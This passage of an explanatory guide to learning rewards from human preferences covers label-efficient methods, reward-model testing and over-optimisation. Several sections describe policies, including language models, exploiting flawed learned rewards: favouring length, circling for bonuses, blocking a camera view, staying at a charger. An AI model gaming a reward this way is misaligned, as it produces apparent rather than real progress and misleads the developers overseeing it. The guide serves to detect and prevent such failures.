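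The test in step 3 uses −ln q, where q is the probability that the reward model gives to the embedding's choice. The system keeps the label if this is below

−ln ρ + αρ + βs.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels kept in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the −ln q values, and α is 0.5. The tolerance β falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the system keeps labels with q above 16% at the start of training and above 29% at the end. A pair therefore counts as uncertain only when the reward model clearly disagrees with the embedding. If the reward model favours neither option, q is 50%, and the system keeps the embedding's label and does not send the pair to the oracle.

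Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. On most of them, it matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle answers. It needed 64% fewer answers for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. The embedding alone failed on these tasks. An earlier version of the method, described in *Preference VLM* (2025), matched PEBBLE with half the labels on five of the same tasks.

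An embedding tuned on one task can also help with the next. After learning to close a window or open a door, ROVED learned to open a window or a drawer with 75% to 90% fewer answers than PEBBLE. In the best case, it needed 2,500 answers instead of 25,000. At three to five seconds per answer, that would reduce a person's work from 21–35 hours to 2–3.5 hours. These figures exclude the answers used for the first task.

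Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether the answers in these experiments came from a person or a simulated reward, but they ran PEBBLE with up to 30,000 answers, which makes a simulated reward much more likely. In separate tests, the oracle was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large vision-language model from Google. ROVED did at least as well with 10,000 Gemini answers as an existing method did with 20,000. At about five seconds per answer, this saves roughly 14 hours of waiting.

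ROVED needs fewer oracle labels only partly because it chooses which pairs to send to the oracle. When Ghosh and colleagues sent random pairs instead, ROVED did worse but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle answers. The machine labels therefore seem to help too.

### Reusing preferences from earlier tasks

People often want similar things from a robot on different tasks, such as approaching an object directly and moving smoothly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, use human comparisons from earlier tasks to label pairs on a new one, where nobody answers any questions:

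1. People label 100 pairs on each earlier task.
2. A network turns every clip into a vector, and the system represents each pair by the difference between its two vectors. A second network compresses these differences so that pairs from different tasks become comparable. A reward model trains on the same labels.
3. On the new task, the system matches new pairs with old ones using optimal transport, which spreads each new pair's weight over the old pairs that play a similar role among their neighbours.
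4. Each new pair takes the label favoured by most of its weight.
5. The reward model from step 2 continues training on these labels, giving more influence to the more reliable ones.

The reliability of a label is the share of the weight that supports it, multiplied by a measure of how familiar the pair is. Suppose 70% of a new pair's weight goes to old pairs in which the first clip won, and the second network reconstructs the new pair about as accurately as the average old pair. The reliability is 0.7 × e⁻¹ = 0.26. If the reconstruction error is twice as large, the reliability falls to 0.7 × e⁻² = 0.09.

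The matching uses only distances between pairs within each task, which may be a weakness. Swapping the two clips in every new pair reverses all the correct labels, but it leaves the distances unchanged if the encoding treats both clips alike. The method could then get most labels backwards. This seems to be rare in practice, since the method's labels were more accurate than those of the alternatives. A developer could guard against it by checking whether the transferred reward model agrees with most labels in each batch.

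PrefO2O performed best among the transfer methods on simulated arm and walking tasks, typically with two or three earlier tasks to learn from. Switching to a different robot reduced its performance by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. An older method, which matches raw movements directly, succeeded in 2 of the stacking trials and 1 of the container trials.

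Wang and colleagues also claim that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback. However, on the new tasks, the strong preference-based competitor learned from simulated answers. The only preference-based competitor that received human answers on those tasks got 100 and did badly, probably because it was designed for thousands of labels from about ten earlier tasks.

Transfer saves the most labels when a developer plans many related tasks for the same people. It can't supply a preference that didn't matter in the earlier tasks, so comparisons about stacking cubes won't show how gently a robot should hold an egg.

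### Arranging responses in a tree

Developers of language models can improve the data by changing how the model generates the responses that people compare. Usually the model writes each response independently. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have it write responses that branch from shared beginnings, like a tree. Two answers to a maths problem might set up the same equation and then solve it differently, so people compare only how they solve it. If the tree splits in two at each branching point, about half of randomly chosen pairs still differ from the start, so the data also includes comparisons of whole responses.

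One theory treats responses as points in a network, connected either by comparisons or by similarities the model learned in pretraining. To estimate which of two responses is better, the reward model has to combine evidence along a path between them, and each link adds uncertainty. According to the theory, tree-structured sets of responses work better when responses are very varied and labels are scarce, independent responses work better when responses are just as varied but labels are plentiful, and the two work equally well in less varied domains.

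In the case that favours trees, they reduce uncertainty by a factor of about

(ln n)¹⁻ᵅ / ln ln n,

where n is the number of comparisons. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly responses within a group become alike as one divides them into more groups. With 20,000 comparisons, the factor is 1.4 if α is 0.5 but 0.7 if α is 0.8, which would mean that trees do worse. The formula also leaves out constant factors, so it can't show which arrangement is better for a dataset of this size.

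The experiment is therefore more informative. Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 comparisons of each type for three tasks, fitted reward models, and used them to train 7-billion-parameter language models. The table shows how often the model trained with trees beat the one trained with independent responses, and how much less text a labeller would have to read.

| Task | Win rate for trees (%) | Reduction in text (%) |
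|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74 | 26 |
| Maths problems | 63 | 25 |
| Dialogue summaries | 58 | under 1 |
| Average | 65 | 21 |

The largest gain came in conversation, where responses vary most, which fits the theory. But GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates mainly show that trees helped the models learn GPT-4's preferences. Qiu and colleagues used the same number of comparisons throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether the advantage disappears when labels are plentiful. Still, the method is easy to try because it needs no change to the training code.

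### A budget with human and machine labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs. A machine labels 800 of them with 85% accuracy, and people label the other 200 with 95% accuracy. The number of correct labels is

800 × 0.85 + 200 × 0.95 = 870,

so the overall accuracy is 87%. If the errors are independent, this is a very good deal. A label with 85% accuracy carries at most 0.39 bits and one with 95% accuracy at most 0.71, so the whole set could carry as much information as 637 human labels. People may do worse than 95% if they get only the hardest pairs. At 80%, the overall accuracy would be 84%.

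Machine errors are rarely independent, because the same model makes the same mistake on similar pairs. Suppose a robot is learning to open a drawer. In 15% of the pairs, the gripper only blocks the camera's view of the handle in one clip, and actually holds the handle in the other. The machine always labels the clip with the blocked view as better, but labels every other pair correctly. Its accuracy is still 85%, and the overall accuracy is still 87%.

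Of the 150 pairs of this kind, the machine labels 120 and people label 30. The table compares the systematic error with random errors at the same average rate.

| Labels on the 150 drawer-handle pairs | Random errors | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct machine labels | 102 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Correct human labels (on average) | 28.5 of 30 | 28.5 of 30 |
| Share correct | 87% | 19% |
| Fitted reward gap in favour of holding the handle | 1.90 | −1.45 |

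If the errors are random, the reward model learns that holding the handle is better, but with the systematic error it learns to give a higher reward for blocking the camera. Policy training then makes that behaviour more common, so an error in 12% of all labels can ruin the final policy.

More machine labels would help in the first case and hurt in the second. With 8,000 machine labels and the same 200 human ones, only about 2% of the labels on this kind of pair would be correct. People would have to label at least 134 such pairs to outvote even the original 120 wrong labels. But if the developer noticed the problem and discarded the machine labels on these pairs, the 30 human labels would probably be enough.

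ROVED's results are consistent with this kind of problem. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the embedding fixed instead of tuning it on the oracle's answers, the success rate rose at first and then fell. Tuning can correct a systematic error only if the oracle labels some of the affected pairs. A reward model trained mostly on the embedding's labels may learn the same error, and the two models will then agree, so the system won't send those pairs to the oracle. The problem is even more direct in SURF, because its pseudo-labels come from the reward model itself.

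A developer should therefore use some of the human labels to check a random sample of the pairs that the machine has already labelled. In this example, using 50 of the 200 human labels this way should reveal about seven machine errors. If nearly all of them occur in pairs where the gripper is in front of the handle, the developer should stop using the machine's labels for such pairs, even if its average accuracy looks good.

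## Testing the learned reward

A reward model can have faults that its training labels don't reveal. A developer should test it before training a policy on it, monitor it during that training, and then check the finished policy. Faults found before policy training are the easiest to repair, because fixing them takes only a few more labels.

### Accuracy on new comparisons

The usual first test is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. The developer should split the data by trajectory, or by prompt for a language model. If the same trajectory appears in both the training and test comparisons, the model can do well on the test just by recognising it.

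A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a reward model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 75%, the measured accuracy on 200 comparisons will usually fall between 69% and 81%. Human error also limits how high the measured accuracy can go. Suppose people who see the same pair twice give the same answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, each answer is wrong about 11% of the time, so even a perfect model would agree with only about 89% of the labels.

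High accuracy on held-out preferences doesn't show that a reward model will produce a good policy, though low accuracy is a good reason not to start training one. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared decision trees and neural networks as reward models on three simulated flying tasks. On two of the tasks, the trees reproduced the preference labels more accurately than the networks but led to worse policies. The models had trained on these labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about held-out accuracy.

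If the labels come from a ranking of criteria, as in HERON, the developer should measure accuracy separately for the pairs that each criterion decided. Suppose the top criterion decides 50% of pairs, the second 25%, the third 15% and the rest 10%. If the model's accuracy on these groups is 95%, 85%, 50% and 50%, its overall accuracy is 81%, but it does no better than chance on pairs decided by the third criterion or any below it. To fix this, the developer can add more training pairs that tie on the first two criteria. If that doesn't help, the model's input may lack the necessary information. For example, the text of a program may not show how fast it runs.

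The reward model should also work on trajectories better than any in its training data, because a successful policy will produce them. To test this, the developer can set aside the best tenth of the trajectories, fit a model to comparisons among the others, and check whether it ranks the best tenth above the rest and in the right order. Expert demonstrations can extend the test. The test should also include bad attempts designed to look good, since in the RLR3 audit, ordinary accuracy didn't reveal errors on these. If the model fails, the developer needs comparisons of trajectories from a stronger policy. Passing is encouraging, but the test doesn't cover strange behaviour that a policy may discover later.

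### When different rewards fit the same answers

More than one reward function can fit all the feedback people have given, a problem called partial identifiability. It can remain even with unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues proved that the partial-return model has this problem in cases where the regret model avoids it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the problem matters for a particular use of the reward.

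In one example, an agent drives along a three-lane road and passes balls, squares and triangles. An imaginary person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the learner doesn't know these values. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, it has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

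The rewards that fit all six pieces of feedback form the feasible set. Within this set, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. Most existing methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily, which could produce an error as large as 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. Here that answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82.

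A small worst-case error also means the developer has enough feedback for this purpose, even if many reward functions still fit it. If the error is large, the developer can reduce it by asking for feedback on the differences that matter for the decision.

Their algorithm works with a finite set of states and assumes that comparisons contain no errors. One wrong answer could exclude the true reward from the feasible set. With neural networks, a rough substitute is to have each reward model in an ensemble score the same two policies. If the models rank the policies differently, the labels are not enough to determine which policy is better. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are sufficient, because the models may share a mistake.

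### Ignoring differences that don't matter

A useful measure of distance between reward functions should ignore changes that leave the best policy the same, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed such a measure, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

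C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The average runs over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. This step removes any potential-based shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards, which removes differences of scale, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the corrected rewards always rise and fall in proportion, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

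Suppose an agent moves between two rooms. The first reward gives 1 for moving from left to right. The second adds a potential of 5 for being in the right-hand room. There is no discounting, and the average weights both rooms equally.

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Either reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left to right | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Right to left | 0 | −5 | 0.25 |
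| Stay on the right | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Before the correction, the correlation is 0.85, which would give a distance of 0.27. After it, the two rewards are identical and the distance is 0.

EPIC can show how close a learned reward is to the true one only if someone knows the true one, so it is mainly useful for testing methods on artificial tasks. On a real task, a developer can use it to compare reward models fitted to different people's answers. A large distance between two models would justify looking for the situations where they differ. The distance depends on which states go into the average. Some randomly chosen moves may also be physically impossible, and a neural network's scores for those moves are little more than guesses.

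For a language model that receives one score per finished response, the correction is simpler. The developer can subtract each prompt's average score before calculating the correlation.

### Reward models that people can read

If the reward model is a small decision tree, a person can look for faults directly. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, build one as follows:

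1. Use the comparisons to estimate a total score for each trajectory.
2. Divide the possible situations with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. Each final group of situations is a leaf.
3. Give each leaf the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how long each one stays there.
4. Add the tests that best separate high scores from low ones, then remove tests that don't improve the predictions enough to justify a larger tree.

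Suppose one trajectory averages 0.5 per step and spends 10 steps in a leaf, while another averages 0.1 and spends 5 steps there. The leaf's reward is (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1)/15 = 0.37.

Bewley and Lecue used this method to train a simulated car from comparisons made by 62 people. The resulting policy sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it. The cause was visible in the tree, which rewarded being near the goal but, further away, penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. In the recorded attempts, the car always started facing right and most of the successful ones went straight ahead, so the tree came to reward staying in the corridor itself. The fix is to vary the starting direction or balance the recordings, and then refit the tree.

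Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, represent the reward as a decision tree. Each test sends an input left or right with some probability, so gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss can train the whole tree. After training, the reward can be an average over all leaves (soft) or come from the single most likely leaf (hard). Only the hard version lets a person trace each reward to a few decisions.

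Kalra and Brown tested a learned reward tree on balancing a pole on a cart that also had to stay on a track. The training data came from random behaviour, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. The tree's tests depended mostly on the pole's angle, and none captured the track's limits. A held-out test on more random behaviour would probably have missed this fault. From the usual starting position, the hard version of the tree produced a policy that behaved correctly for all 200 steps. When the cart started near the edge, the policy averaged only 8 correct steps, while one trained on the true reward averaged 172. A neural-network reward had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown had to train a policy to discover it. The fix is to add comparisons between runs that start near the edge.

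Readable reward models usually perform somewhat worse. Bewley and colleagues measured this on the flying tasks with 1,000 simulated comparisons and trees of about 20 leaves. The table shows the median regret ratio, which is 0 for a policy as good as one using the true reward and 1 for a random policy.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chasing another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
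| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The loss is small enough to accept on many tasks where safety matters. The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves and correctly penalised flying below an altitude of 50. It hadn't learned the ideal distance to the other aircraft, which was 20, because none of its tests used a distance threshold below 43.3. One leaf's reward was based on a single moment in one trajectory. Someone reading the tree can find such problems and request comparisons that address them.

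Trees do worse when the input is an image. On a large grid of handwritten digits, Kalra and Brown's policies earned 97.3% of the best possible return with a soft tree, 92.9% with a hard one and 97.7% with a neural network. The tree was already difficult to read with four levels of tests. On the Atari game Breakout, typical scores were 13 to 29 with trees and 49 with a neural network. In Beam Rider, another Atari game, a tree gave no reward for states where the agent had just hit an enemy, possibly because the screen flashes yellow both then and when the agent loses a life. The error was visible in the tree before policy training, but the tree also performed much worse than the neural network. For complex inputs, a developer could use a tree to investigate the labels and a neural network to train the policy, but could then miss faults that only the network has.

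### How over-optimisation develops

Once training starts, the policy moves away from the behaviour that people labelled. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, which would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

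They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce the responses it now gives. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) when the system generated n responses and kept the one with the highest learned score;
- d(α − β ln d) with reinforcement learning.

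The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. In both formulas, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gold score to 1.16.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. A penalty on the KL divergence acted like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this could depend on their settings.

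Direct preference optimisation and similar methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for response length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A newer result links the safe amount of optimisation to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the quality of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

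σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the expected quality of the best draw rises very slowly as the number of draws grows.

If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, these rise to 8.7 and 4.2σ. Thirty times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 28%. Optimising beyond the supported divergence can't raise this maximum and increases the risk of exploiting errors in the reward model.

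To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. They trained versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. The predicted growth with the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. This is good evidence for the general pattern, but the judge was again a model rather than a person. Developers can't measure p directly, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much further to train after collecting more data than for choosing the first stopping point.

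### Signs to watch for during training

Only fresh human judgements can show directly that the learned score no longer matches real quality. At regular intervals, people should compare the current policy's behaviour with an earlier version's, without knowing which is which. If the reward model scores the current policy's response 2 points higher in every pair, people should prefer it 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, much of the apparent improvement isn't real.

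The developer should also record every feedback signal separately, because the total can hide one signal rising at the expense of the others.

| Sign | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The learned score rises but people prefer the earlier policy | Over-optimisation | Go back to the last policy that people preferred, label new pairs and refit the reward model |
| An auxiliary signal rises but the main reward doesn't | The policy collects the bonus without doing the task, for example by going in circles | Use a potential-based bonus, or limit or remove the signal |
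| Responses keep getting longer but not better | The reward model favours length | Add comparisons where the shorter response is better |
| Reward models fitted to the same labels disagree more and more | The policy has moved beyond the labelled behaviour | Ask people about the pairs where the models disagree |

Bewley and Lecue saw the first of these problems when one person supplied about 600 labels during a policy's training. They stopped updating the reward after 100 attempts. The learned score stayed high, but true performance gradually fell. In a lunar-landing game, the reward favoured being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. When they spread a similar number of labels over more of the training, the new reward penalised fast descents and the agent landed more softly. Performance also stopped falling on their other task, a maze. The evidence comes from only one person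 and two tasks, but it suggests that a developer should save some labels for late in training.

### Comparing with a constant reward

A good policy doesn't prove the learned reward was right, because the policy might have done just as well without it. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on tasks where the agent learns only from recorded attempts. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero, or with the average reward, and trained the policy as usual. The table shows three of their 17 tasks.

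| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, moderately good recordings | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Running robot, expert recordings | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the two robot tasks, a constant reward did at least as well as the true one. With no useful reward, the algorithm imitates the recordings, which is enough if they show good behaviour. The maze recordings show an agent going to many different places, so the policy needs a reward that indicates which one is the goal.

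A learned reward's score is easier to interpret alongside the score for a constant reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, rewards learned from comparisons scored 89 to 94 on the hopping task, below the constant reward's 104. In the maze, the best learned reward scored 86 and the constant one −16, so the comparisons clearly helped there. Shin and colleagues found only five tasks where an uninformative reward reduced performance by about 20% or more, and each result averages just three runs. If a learned reward doesn't beat a constant one, the remedy is to test it on more varied recordings or on a goal that the recordings don't already demonstrate.

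Comparing the learned reward with a constant one also matters when the agent can practise. If an episode ends as soon as a pole falls, an agent given a constant reward of 1 per step learns to balance the pole. Kalra and Brown avoided this by making every episode last 200 steps. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a constant reward, so a better comparison for language models is to shuffle the learned scores among the responses to each prompt.

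### Retraining with a different algorithm

A reward can also be tuned too closely to the algorithm that the developer used to test it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used computer experiments to show that a reward that works well with one learning algorithm, or one choice of settings, can work badly with another. They then observed experts designing rewards by trial and error and found the same kind of overfitting.

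When a learned or hand-tuned reward outperforms the true one, as the neural network did on the chase task, it may make learning easier in general, or it may only suit the algorithm used. To find out which, the developer should keep the reward fixed and train new policies with a second algorithm and several learning rates. If performance drops sharply, the developer should choose the reward by its results across several algorithms, judged by the task's real measure of success.

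Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge how good each state and action was on its own, although the agent maximises total reward. For example, a designer might give a delivery robot a reward of 1 for each step carrying a parcel, 0.5 for each step waiting at its charger and 0 for each step driving empty. If the robot carries a parcel for 40% of the steps in a delivery round and drives empty for the rest, it averages 0.4 per step, so it earns more by never leaving the charger. The designer can catch this before training by writing down a few complete trajectories, ranking them by hand and checking that their total rewards give the same order.
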